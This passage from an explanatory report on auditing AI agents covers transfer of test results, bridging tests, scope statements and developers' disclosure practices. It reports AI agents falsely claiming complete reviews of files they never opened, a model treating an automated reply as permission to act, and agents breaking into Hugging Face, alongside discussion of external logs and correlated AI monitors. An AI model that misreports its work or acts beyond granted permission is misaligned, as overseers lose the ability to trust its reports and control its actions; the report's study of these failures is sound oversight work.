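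Auditors would need to record the features of each request that affect whether the agent fails, collect the same features from real Korean requests, and justify leaving out each marker they omit. The payment tool changes how the agent's decisions lead to harm, so its marker belongs on the outcome, and reweighting the old results cannot produce a rate of wrong payments.

This is harder than listing caveats, which may be why few people do it. Pearl and Bareinboim write that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

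### What the domain adaptation bound can say

Machine learning has its own theory of transfer, which limits the error in a new setting without requiring a causal diagram. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier such as a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then sorts someone else's. Leaving aside sampling error, their bound is

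ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ.

The error of the classifier h in the target setting, ε_T(h), is at most the sum of three terms:

- **ε_S(h)** is its error in the source setting, where the testing took place.
- **d** measures how different the inputs are, on a scale from 0 to 2. It is estimated by how well a program can tell source inputs from target inputs, without needing to know the right answers.
- **λ** is the combined error, over both settings, of the single rule that does best on the two together.

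If the source error is 1%, d is 0.06 and λ is 2%, the target error is at most 1% + 3% + 2% = 6%.

The λ term covers cases where the same input needs different answers. Suppose Korean customers may return worn shoes and English customers may not, and neither the request nor the agent's instructions specify which policy applies. No single rule can then be right for both groups, however similar their requests look. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes this term as impossible to estimate. An auditor would need correct answers for Korean requests even to try, and with enough of those could measure the Korean error rate directly.

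The bound is also useless for a change of language. Almost any program can distinguish Korean from English, so unless the set of rules is very tightly restricted, d is 2 and the bound is over 100%. The sampling error is also a problem, because it grows with the flexibility of the set of rules that h belongs to, measured by its VC dimension. Even for a VC dimension of 10, far below that of a language model, and with 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each setting, Ben-David and colleagues' formula adds about 20 points at 95% confidence.

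Finally, the theorem is about classifiers that give yes-or-no answers to independently drawn inputs, whereas an agent takes many steps that affect one another. It therefore applies much better to a simple filter that flags suspicious receipts than to the agent as a whole. An auditor could still use the three terms to ask how well the system did in the test, how much the new inputs differ, and whether the right answers have changed.

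### Borrowing strength from other conditions

Ten Korean runs without a failure give, on their own, an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. If the agent also did well in 29 other conditions, 26% seems too pessimistic. Hierarchical models use the other results by treating the failure rates of all conditions as draws from a common distribution, which is estimated from the data. This approach, often called partial pooling, pulls the estimate for a condition with little data towards the average.

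The beta-binomial model is a common hierarchical model for counts of successes and failures. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses it to compare two simulated models on three tasks, one with very few questions. Ordinary resampling wrongly showed no difference between the two, while the beta-binomial model reduced the influence of the small task.

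In this model, a beta distribution with parameters a and b acts like earlier experience of a failures and b successes. For a condition with x failures in n runs, the estimated failure rate is

(a + x) / (a + b + n).

Suppose the other conditions suggest a beta prior with a = 1 and b = 49, equivalent to one failure in 50 runs. After ten Korean runs with no failures, the estimated failure rate in Korean is 1/60, or 1.7%. The 95% upper bound is 5%, compared with 26% from the ten Korean runs alone.

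Even with no Korean runs, the model would give an upper bound of 6%, based entirely on the assumption that Korean is like a random draw from the same population as the tested conditions. That assumption may be reasonable for a ninth European language after eight others have been tested, but it is much weaker for Korean. It is indefensible for a payment tool when every tool tested before it only looked things up or filed requests.

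Statisticians disagree about how cautious to be when they have seen no failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". It recommends using all the available information and reporting the full range of uncertainty, and it warns that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. Planning for a 26% failure rate in each of 30 conditions, for example, would be absurd. But the paper's advice depends on having relevant information, so the worst-case bound is the better choice when the auditor can't explain why the conditions should be alike.

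Pooling can also work better on some sets of tasks than on others. *HSPR* (2026) estimates an agent's full score on coding benchmarks from 5% to 20% of the tasks, using the results of earlier agents to fill in the rest. It reports that a method called ATLAS-port was off by an average of 1.0 points on one set of tasks and 7.7 points on another. To support pooling, an audit would need to cover many conditions, publish the counts for each, and leave some conditions out of the model to check how well it predicts them.

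### Designing a bridging test

The auditor can test an assumption instead of defending it. A bridging test is a small test in a new condition that checks whether an existing result still holds there. For example, the auditor could run the same agent with the same tools on English and Korean requests and see whether it fails much more often in Korean.

"Much more" needs a number, chosen before the test. Suppose the agent fails on 2% of English requests, and the retailer will accept a Korean rate up to 2 points higher. The auditor assumes that the Korean rate is at least 2 points higher unless the data show otherwise. If p is the failure rate in both languages and δ is the margin, the normal approximation gives the number of runs in each language as

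n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ².

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly passing an agent at the margin to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good in both languages. With p = 0.02 and δ = 0.02, the result is 6.18 × 0.0392 / 0.0004, or about 606 runs in each language. If the agent fails 12 times in English, it can fail up to 15 times in Korean and still pass.

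The required number changes quickly with the failure rate and the margin:

| Failure rate in English | Margin | Runs in each language |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 points | 606 |
| 2% | 1 point | 2,424 |
| 10% | 5 points | 446 |
| 10% | 2 points | 2,783 |

The refund agent failed on 10% of its 200 English requests. If it fails equally often in Korean, testing 200 Korean requests would have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of about 7.5 points or more, but a lower chance of ruling out smaller rises. The size of the rise an auditor accepts also matters, because accepting 2 points would let a 2% failure rate double. That may be tolerable for refund requests that staff will check, but not for payments that nobody can reverse.

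An agent can fail a bridging test even when the true difference between its failure rates is within the margin. If its true failure rate were 3% in Korean and 2% in English, it would pass the 606-run test only about 30% of the time.

Using translations of the same requests can make the test smaller. The number of requests needed then depends on how often the agent succeeds in one language and fails in the other. If that happens with 2% of requests, about 310 pairs are enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that such paired comparisons can be several times more powerful than comparing averages. The paper also compares two samples from the same model, where there should be no difference. An auditor could do this by running the English requests twice. If the test finds a gap between the runs, something is wrong with the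 test.

In a positive control, the auditor damages the agent on purpose and checks that the test detects the damage. This requires knowing the correct result. Chen tried to apply a set of these checks to a second agent benchmark, but its logs didn't contain enough information to reconstruct the correct final state, so Chen reported no detection rate for that benchmark.

The 606 runs should use 606 different requests, not 61 requests repeated about ten times each. With only about a dozen failures expected in each language, the normal approximation is rough, so the auditor should check the plan with exact calculations or a simulation.

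Two successful bridging tests don't necessarily show that an agent will work when both conditions change at once. One test might show that the agent works in Korean with the old tools, and the other that it works in English with the payment tool, but neither tests the payment tool in Korean. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that every step in a chain of inferences needs its own evidence, because the conditions at the end of one study may not be those at the start of the next.

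### Covering every pair of conditions

The company in the opening example has 5 domains, 8 languages, 4 tool sets and 3 risk levels. That makes 480 conditions, too many to run a bridging test for each. Software testers face the same problem with programs that have many settings, and often make sure that every pair of settings occurs together in at least one test.

For the 480 conditions, this takes at least 40 tests, because there are 5 × 8 = 40 pairs of a domain and a language, and each test can include only one pair. Forty tests are also enough. One way to choose them is to number the domains from 0 to 4 and the languages from 0 to 7, test each pair once, and add its two numbers. The remainder after dividing the sum by 4 gives the tool set (0 to 3), and the remainder after dividing it by 3 gives the risk level (0 to 2). For example, domain 2 and language 5 add up to 7, so that test uses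 tool set 3 and risk level 1.

These 40 tests cover all 143 pairs of values. Changing one thing at a time from a base condition takes only 17 tests but covers just 54 of the pairs. If the base is English with the old tools, that plan would never test Korean with the payment tool.

Some combinations may be impossible, such as a high-risk payment with read-only tools. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes how testers exclude invalid combinations and lists programs that generate the tests, such as ACTS and PICT. Excluding combinations can change how many tests are needed.

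For ordinary software, covering all pairs of settings can detect every fault caused by one or two settings, according to *Better Safe Than Sorry!* (2023). *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which tests of two- to four-way combinations could find more than 90% of software failures. It still recommends adding other methods, such as random testing, because larger combinations can also cause faults. Covering every three-way combination in the example would take at least 8 × 5 × 4 = 160 tests.

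The guarantee is weaker for agents because a pair of conditions may make them fail on only some runs. One run will reveal a failure that happens every time, but it has a 90% chance of missing one that happens 10% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer failure at least once, the auditor needs 29 runs of each test, or 1,160 in all.

One run per pair therefore finds gross failures but doesn't measure failure rates. If the agent sends money to the wrong card in its only Korean payment test, the retailer has good reason to investigate before paying for hundreds more runs. If the agent sends the money correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate in that condition is still 95%.

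## How to state what an audit did not cover

If an audit tests 200 refund requests in English and one payment in Korean, recording both as "passed" gives them the same weight. A scope statement should prevent this by letting readers look up any planned use of the agent and see how much evidence there is for it.

### What goes into a scope statement

The statement begins with the facts that identify the agent and the test. Suppose the retailer's auditor adds two small tests to the original 200 English requests: 20 requests in Korean, and 12 English requests with doctored receipts. Both use the original tools, with staff approving every refund. The entries, all invented, might look like this:

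| Item | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model | The provider's full version number, fixed so that updates don't apply automatically |
| Scaffold | Version 2.3, with its standing instructions, memory settings and step limit |
| Tasks | Refunds of up to $200 for clothes and shoes; no exchanges or delivery complaints |
| Languages | Main test: English throughout. Korean test: requests and receipts in Korean; instructions, tool descriptions and order records in English; a Korean speaker scored the runs |
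| Tools and permissions | Order lookup and policy search (read only); refund filing (creates a request that staff must approve) |
| Risk | Up to $200 per case; staff can stop a refund before any money moves; fraud attempts in 12 cases only |
| Runs | 232 different requests, one run each |
| Dates | Tested 2–6 March 2026; expires after three months, or earlier if a listed change occurs |

A provider can update a model without changing its product name, so the name alone doesn't identify which version the auditor tested. The entry for languages shows which parts of the system were in Korean, and the entry for runs counts different requests, not repeats.

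### Five labels for conditions

The second part of the statement gives every condition one of five labels:

- *Tested*: the auditor ran enough different cases to reach a precision chosen in advance.
- *Thinly tested*: the auditor ran some cases, but too few for that precision.
- *Inferred*: the auditor ran no cases, but gives a reason, which readers can check, why a result from a tested condition should hold here too.
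- *Not tested*: the agent may meet this condition in use, and there is neither a test nor a good reason to expect a particular result.
- *Excluded from permitted use*: the company has agreed to keep the agent out of this condition, and the statement names the control that does so.

For the refund agent, the completed table might be:

| Condition | Label | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| English refunds, original tools, staff approval | Tested | 180 of 200 correct; 8 of the 20 errors were bad refund requests that staff would have to catch |
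| The same, with a doctored receipt | Thinly tested | No bad request in 12 attempts; the true rate could be as high as 22% |
| Korean refunds, original tools, staff approval | Thinly tested | 16 of 20 correct; the true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94% |
| English refunds with a faster order lookup | Inferred | Same name, description, inputs and permissions; returned identical records for all 200 test orders |
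| Korean refunds with a doctored receipt | Not tested | No runs |
| Conversations long enough for the scaffold to summarise earlier messages | Not tested | The longest test conversation had nine messages |
| Any refund through the payment tool | Excluded | The retailer has removed the tool in both countries |
| Refunds over $200, exchanges, delivery complaints, other languages | Excluded | Software sends these cases to staff |

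The retailer must treat "not tested" and "excluded" differently. The audit did not test doctored receipts from Korean customers, but one could arrive at any time, so the retailer must test that condition, block it or knowingly accept the risk. The agent can no longer use the excluded payment tool, so the lack of evidence about it does no harm for now.

"Inferred" is the easiest label to abuse. An auditor could apply it to every language by giving the reason "the model is multilingual". The reason given for the order lookup is better because anyone with the 200 test orders can check it. If the auditor can't give a reason that others can check, the right label is "not tested".

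The rows also show weak results that a single total would hide. Across all three tests, the agent handled 208 of 232 requests correctly, again 90%, but only 80% in Korean. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a real example from software that looks for agents with more permissions than they need. The software's overall F1 score was 0.654, but its scores on the six data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961.

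### Rewriting "the agent is safe for customer support"

The table doesn't support the conclusion that "the agent is safe for customer support". It supports something longer:

> Between 2 and 6 March 2026, this version of the agent correctly handled 180 of 200 English refund requests (90%, with a 95% interval of 85% to 94%). It filed 8 bad refund requests (4%), which staff would have had to catch. It had no tool that could move money. There is too little evidence to draw conclusions about Korean requests or doctored receipts. The audit does not cover payments without staff approval, and the retailer has removed the payment tool.

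The new wording replaces "safe" with a count of harmful errors and "customer support" with the one task the auditor tested. It does not cover the next version of the agent. Zhao likewise says that an evaluation's records can't settle whether its results transfer to a new deployment.

The claim "our agent is safe" does not meet Zhao's definition of an auditable claim, whatever the records contain. Before a claim can be checked, someone must specify four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the question and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

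Zhao works through an invented firm's claim that "a person approves every external email". The checkable version covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. For each one, a signed-in person must have approved the recipient and the exact attachment beforehand. The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts:

- *Contradicted*: the mail gateway delivered an email from the agent for which a complete approval log contains no approval.
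- *Supported*: there is evidence that the records captured every such email, and each one has a matching approval.
- *Undecidable*: a record that would settle the question is missing, for example because the firm lost an hour of its approval log. The auditor names the missing record.

A single email that breaks the rule is enough to contradict the claim that the agent obeyed it, but supporting the claim requires complete records. If the agent's own log is the only record, an agent that broke the rule and left out the entry produces the same log as an agent that obeyed. An auditor therefore can't soundly mark the claim "supported" from that log alone.

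The retailer's claim that staff approve every refund needs the same treatment. The auditor could compare the approval log with the payment processor's records, which the agent doesn't write. If part of the approval log is missing, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the claim is true. That is a gap in the records of what the agent did, whereas "not tested" means nobody ran the agent in that condition.

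### What earlier proposals contribute

The labels combine ideas from proposals that describe different things: the audit, the agent's permitted use, or the evidence behind a claim.

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, concentrate on the audit. From 25 earlier papers and interviews with 10 experts, they derive six features that a report should cover:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
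- what they evaluated, and what would make the findings obsolete
- how they evaluated it
- what access, time, computing power and money they had
- how the auditors were chosen and paid
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can request corrections

For each feature, the auditors should also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations, because these affect how much readers can rely on a label. For example, twelve failed attacks are weaker evidence if the auditor devised them in one afternoon than if a specialist spent a month on them.

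The idea of describing permitted use comes from automated driving, where a system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as motorways in dry weather. Khlaaf (2023) extends the concept to AI in general in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. She argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model without such limits, because it has too many possible applications. She adds that a system can work as its designers intended and still cause harm. The retailer therefore needs results for the rule "never refund a stranger's card" as well as for "refund the right amount".

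Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, turn these limits into a formal operational envelope:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

Π is the set of actions the agent may take, Σ the subjects it may reason about, Φ the safety rules that must always hold, Γ the regulations that apply, and Λ the level of autonomy. In one of their examples, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a transaction and file a report, but it may not approve a loan, and it must never tell customers that it has reported them. A run complies only if every step uses an action in Π, stays within Σ, and satisfies the rules in Φ and Γ.

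Software can check much of this automatically, but the envelope mainly records what the agent is allowed to do, which may include acting in conditions that nobody has tested. In their pilot, Tuan and Sanyal withheld 30% of the rule base from the scenario generator to avoid circular results, and the test scenarios it produced covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements. A certificate based on those scenarios should list the requirements they did not cover.

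*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) combines permission and evidence in a Profile of one deployed agent, including its model, scaffold, tools and credentials. The Profile lists the agent's domain, level of autonomy, permitted and prohibited actions, and controls. It also states what is out of scope and which changes void the Profile. In the paper's example, a coding agent may propose changes but not merge them, and customer-facing systems are out of scope.

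Every Profile also has an assurance level. At Level 1, the company only compiles its documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent. At Level 2, it tests the agent itself, and at Level 3 an independent assessor does so. Each of the four parts can have its own level, and the overall level is the lowest of them:

L = min(L_autonomy, L_domain, L_actions, L_controls).

This rule prevents strong evidence about one part, such as the controls, from making up for weak evidence about another, such as the domain. But a level for each part doesn't show whether the assessor tried a particular combination, such as the payment tool in Korean. Hsu and colleagues also ask for a coverage record that flags gaps, and the five labels are one way to write it.

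We don't yet know whether any of this helps readers make better decisions. Hsu and colleagues' draft describes compiling Profiles for real agents as the next step, and Zhao's worked example uses invented records.

### Two older ways of limiting a conclusion

Financial auditors have rules for what to report when they can't obtain evidence. If the gap could matter but affects only part of the accounts, they give a qualified opinion, which names the exception. If its possible effects are material and pervasive, they disclaim an opinion on the accounts as a whole. An agent's auditor could follow the same rules. The auditor would name a few untested requests about gift cards as an exception, but should give no overall conclusion if 30% of the agent's real work is untested.

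Testing laboratories are accredited for specific tests and methods, and they may not present other work as accredited. An audit's scope statement should work the same way, so that any condition missing from the table counts as not tested. The comparison is limited, because accreditation shows that a laboratory is competent to run a test, not that every product it tests is safe.

### Making the statement take effect

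A statement in a report won't stop the agent from accepting a request it was never tested on, so the retailer has to turn the labels into permissions. Removing the payment tool from the agent's software is more reliable than telling the agent not to use it, because an agent can fail to follow an instruction. The refund-filing tool can reject amounts over $200, and a language filter can pass French requests to staff.

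Hsu and colleagues describe how this might work at a bank. An agent that investigates failed payments may read records, analyse them, draft messages and write internal notes, but it may not move funds. If it tries to, the bank's software blocks the call and logs the attempt. When the vendor releases a new version of the model, the bank suspends the Profile until someone retests the agent.

Software can't detect every boundary. A customer may ask for an ordinary refund and then mention that the shoes caused an injury. Hsu and colleagues want the agent itself to recognise when a case falls outside its domain, and then stop, refuse or pass it to a person. The auditor should test this with cases just inside and just outside the boundary, counting both the outside cases the agent kept and the ordinary refunds it passed on needlessly. A person must also be available to take the case. In the UK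 institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission to go ahead.

The approval step needs its own evidence. If the logs show that people accept proposals by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. They would check how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and insert some wrong proposals to see whether reviewers notice. Suppose the retailer plants 50 bad refund requests and its staff catch 30. If the agent files bad requests in 4% of cases, bad refunds would go through in 1.6% of cases, eight times the rate in the earlier example, where staff caught 95% of bad requests.

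### Changes that trigger a retest

A scope statement should name in advance the changes that end its validity. Staufer and colleagues suggest substantial fine-tuning, new system components and a new context of use. Hsu and colleagues add more consequential actions, the removal of an important control, and new ways for agents to delegate work to each other. For the refund agent, the list might be:

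| Change | What lapses | What the retailer does next |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, or a scaffold change that could alter behaviour | All results | Repeat the English test and the doctored receipts |
| New tool that can move money, delete records or contact outsiders | All safety results | Test the tool on a dummy account |
| Staff stop approving refunds, or approve them by reflex | Results that rely on staff catching errors | Test the agent without counting on staff |
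| A second agent takes over part of the work | All safety results | Test the two agents together |
| New language, country or task | No existing row; the new one starts as "not tested" | Run a bridging test or block the condition |
| Thinly tested or untested conditions become a larger share of use | The overall conclusion | Recalculate it and test the growing condition |
| A serious failure in a tested condition | That row, and any row inferred from it | Find the cause and retest |
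| Three months pass | All results | Renew the statement or withdraw it |

Hsu and colleagues would normally void the whole Profile when an agent enters a new domain. Labelling each row allows a narrower response, since launching the agent in France doesn't make its English results wrong. Hsu and colleagues list how much retesting each change needs as an open research question.

The expiry date is for changes that nobody notices, such as a gradual shift in what customers ask. Both worked examples in the Profile proposal expire after one month. Three months for the refund agent is equally arbitrary, but a limit keeps an old result from remaining valid by default.

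### When an AI agent carries out the audit

Auditors increasingly use agents themselves, for example to check every transaction instead of a sample. The scope statement may then depend on an agent's account of what it examined. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such accounts are accurate.

They gave 12 models five review jobs, such as checking 100 files of billing software for security problems or 240 mathematical proofs for errors. Each model attempted each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five. The prompt asked the agent to report the scope of its review, and the researchers compared that report with the text its tools had returned. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. They had also planted defects in the files:

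| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and disclosed it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading because the agent hid the gap or claimed there was none. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full.

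Omissions can be harder to spot. In one security review, GPT-5.6-terra opened 75 of the 100 files. Its scope statement listed the areas it had covered, such as logins, data exports and every registered web route, but didn't mention the other 25 files. The model never claimed to have read every file, but a reader could still assume it had. It also reported only two of the four planted defects, though it had read all four files containing them. A list of opened files would have shown the gap in coverage but not the two missed defects.

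The honest reviews missed the most defects, partly because many of them were reviews of the proofs, where errors were hard to find. Disclosing a gap tells the reader what still needs checking, though it doesn't make the review better. In another run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, broke that number down by folder, and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap".

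Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to be demanding and refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus, so these percentages don't apply to agent work in general. A language model classified each incomplete review as honest or not, although repeating the classification changed the main rates by less than one percentage point.

In a separate experiment with six models, requiring the agent to share the work with subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The number of misleading reviews also fell, from about 276 to 183. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, so when a review was incomplete, the agent was even less likely to disclose the gaps.

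An AI auditor shouldn't write its own coverage figures, because software can calculate them from the tool log. If a retailer asks an agent to review 2,000 refund conversations, the report should show how many the agent opened, how much of each it read, and which ones it skipped. Software outside the agent's control should keep that log. Zhao cites an experiment in which integrity checks on a scaffold's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the scaffold caught all 28.

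Even an authentic log may be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe a system that recorded the contents of web pages. For 74 addresses, the record ended at exactly the system's size limit, so it may have covered only part of the page. They propose that every important record state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it left out and why. Their rule that "unknown scope is not coverage" applies to records without this information.

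Asking a second AI to check the first is less useful if both have the same blind spots. Suppose each misses a given fault with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each misses 20% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%. Adding more reviewers of the same kind soon stops helping, because n of them are worth only

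n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. That correlation is an illustration, not a measurement, but it explains why Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit partly on whether the auditor and the agent share a model family, tools or safeguards. For the refund agent, a person should repeat some of the AI auditor's checks and look at a sample of the conversations it didn't open.

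### Objections to listing exclusions

An auditor doesn't have to name every language, tool and odd request that the agent didn't face, if anything missing from the table counts as not tested. This rule answers the most common practical objection, that the list would never end. The statement needs to name only the untested conditions that a reader might otherwise assume the audit covered, such as those that are common in real use, potentially damaging or part of the company's advertising. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask for a reason for each class of exclusion, not for each item.

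Some gaps will still go unstated because nobody thought of them. Tuan and Sanyal describe a screening agent at a Vietnamese bank that handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a sanctions list because a faulty conversion rule had dropped the accent marks from Vietnamese names. A row labelled "Vietnamese: tested" could easily have hidden this problem. More detail about which names the auditor tried might have helped a careful reader notice it.

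Scope statements could also turn into boilerplate. A buyer learns nothing from "Results may not generalise to all settings", which is true of every audit. "The longest test conversation had nine messages" is much more useful, because buyers can compare that with their own conversations and an inspector can check it. Linking the labels to permissions also helps, because careless entries then have consequences. For example, if the auditor wrongly marks Korean requests as excluded, the agent stops serving Korean customers and someone will complain. A company can still copy last year's table, so the version numbers, dates and run counts should come directly from the test records.

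The objection about attackers is stronger. Fraudsters can learn what to try from a public table showing that nobody has tested Korean requests with doctored receipts. But secrecy offers limited protection, because fraudsters can test the agent themselves by submitting receipts. It also leaves buyers unable to prepare for a gap they don't know about. The retailer's best response is to close the gap or block the condition before publishing the table. An "excluded" entry is of little use to an attacker if the tool has actually been removed.

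Where a weakness remains, the auditor can publish the condition it tested and withhold the method. The public table would show that the auditor tried 12 doctored receipts, but only the retailer and its regulator would also receive the receipts. Smyth and colleagues similarly published their test's method and results but plan to give the files and planted defects only to researchers they have vetted, partly so that future models can't train on them.

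Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting confidential details. A redacted row should stay visible in the table, and a reader who can't see the evidence should treat that condition as not tested.

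## What published audits disclose and what rules require

Few companies publish anything like the refund agent's table. For most well-known agents, a buyer can't find any safety results, let alone a list of untested conditions.

### What developers publish about their agents

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected the public information about 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from websites, documentation and papers, and gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. Developers sent substantive comments on only four of the agents. These are some of the findings on testing:

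| What the public can find | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information about outside testing | 23 |
| Documented outside testing | 3 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |

A system card is a developer's own report on a system's tests and risks. The four agents that have system cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other developers may point buyers to a card for the underlying model, but that card doesn't cover the scaffold, tools and instructions that turn the model into their agent.

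A missing entry means only that the researchers found nothing public. Some developers may test their agents thoroughly without publishing the results, but buyers can't use unpublished results or tell which developers tested thoroughly.

The retailer would probably build its refund agent on a business platform, and these platforms disclosed the least about safety. The researchers found no public information for 66% of the platforms' safety fields, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. HubSpot, for example, had a security firm try to break into its Breeze platform but published neither the method nor the results.

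Responsibility for testing is also split between companies. A platform's developer can't foresee every business that will use it, and the business can't inspect the underlying model. Nearly all 30 agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and Staufer and colleagues suggest this could simplify evaluation by letting evaluators concentrate on a few models. The retailer would still have to test its own agent, since scaffolds and tools can change a model's results.

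### What evaluation reports leave out

The reports that developers and evaluators publish often omit details a reader needs to judge how far the results transfer. For *Audit Cards*, Staufer and colleagues reviewed 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published between October 2023 and February 2025. They scored each report on nine items, giving 0 points for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account.

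The reports scored highest on limitations (an average of 1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25). They scored lowest on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and on the integrity of the process (0.15), which covers how the auditors were selected and paid. Only seven of the 20 reports specified the evaluators' access to the model, computing power or time. None gave criteria for when its findings would become obsolete, so readers can't tell which model update should make them stop relying on those findings.

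Eighteen reports acknowledged some limitations, but ten of them did so only minimally, so the score for limitations is less reassuring than it looks. The paper on Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere, discusses in detail how well its findings transfer between languages and the limits of its prompts and evaluation tools. A system card from OpenAI, by contrast, mentions gaps in what the company tested, such as classified information, but not the main weaknesses of its procedures.

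Disclosure also varies within companies, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44 across the nine items. These scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the tests were. A report that discloses and justifies having had no outside review gets full marks for that item. Most of the 20 reports cover models rather than complete agents, and all predate the 2026 systems.

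### Limits that recent reports admit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is more explicit about its limits. It assesses the risk from misaligned agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use inside their own companies. It begins with the assessment period, 16 February to 16 March 2026, and then states that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

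The report also excludes a whole type of risk, the indirect undermining of human control. URIBurner's summary of the report, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, links to a section on this risk that METR labelled as not in scope. A buyer who wants to know about Korean requests or payment tools still needs to know which conditions the evaluators tried for the risks they did assess.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and they disclosed that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Smyth and colleagues' tests give reason to take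 this warning seriously, because the AI reviewers in them often claimed to have read files they never opened.

In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI acknowledges that its tests can't put a model in every possible environment, and says it is working to cover more deployment harnesses, realistic research workloads and longer interactions. The retailer could learn from this list that its scaffold and long customer conversations may differ from OpenAI's tests, but the list doesn't include languages.

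The same post describes a rare comparison between test results and real use. OpenAI found that models that often reason about the evaluation itself heeded warnings more often in production than in similar test cases. Someone relying on the tests would have overestimated how often these models ignore warnings. But models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in production, so the tests were more useful for comparing models than for predicting their rates of misbehaviour. The same was true of the comparison of unsafe behaviour across economic sectors. OpenAI was reporting on its own models, and outside researchers would need similar access to check its findings.

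Apollo Research, which evaluates models for signs of scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test shortly before release can miss an entire stage of an agent's use. Company staff may use a model internally long before its release, and the risk then depends partly on whether the company monitors all of that use. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A scope statement for a pre-release test should therefore specify whether the test covered internal use.

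### Access and the right to publish

Auditors can't list everything they left untested unless they know what a company's systems contain. In October 2026, METR proposed a method for assessing alignment that aims to establish the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's agents. For independent experiments, METR wants access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This includes the training code and the company's simulation tools.

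OpenAI's arrangement with METR falls short of that. On 16 November, OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, in a footnote to the announcement, describes the scope of METR's work as "less expansive" than METR proposed. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Mother Jones isn't a neutral critic, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but it is quoting OpenAI's own description of METR's work.

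Apollo negotiated terms that should make some gaps in its assessment of OpenAI visible. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's plan to have six people work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The team will assess four claims, including that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers and that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. Each report will list its limitations, "including questions we couldn't assess".

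OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If information is removed, Apollo can explain how that affects its conclusions. These are promises about reports that Apollo has not yet published, so they don't show how well the arrangement works.

Anthropic gives different evaluators different rights. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like that of its employees. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, describes three levels:

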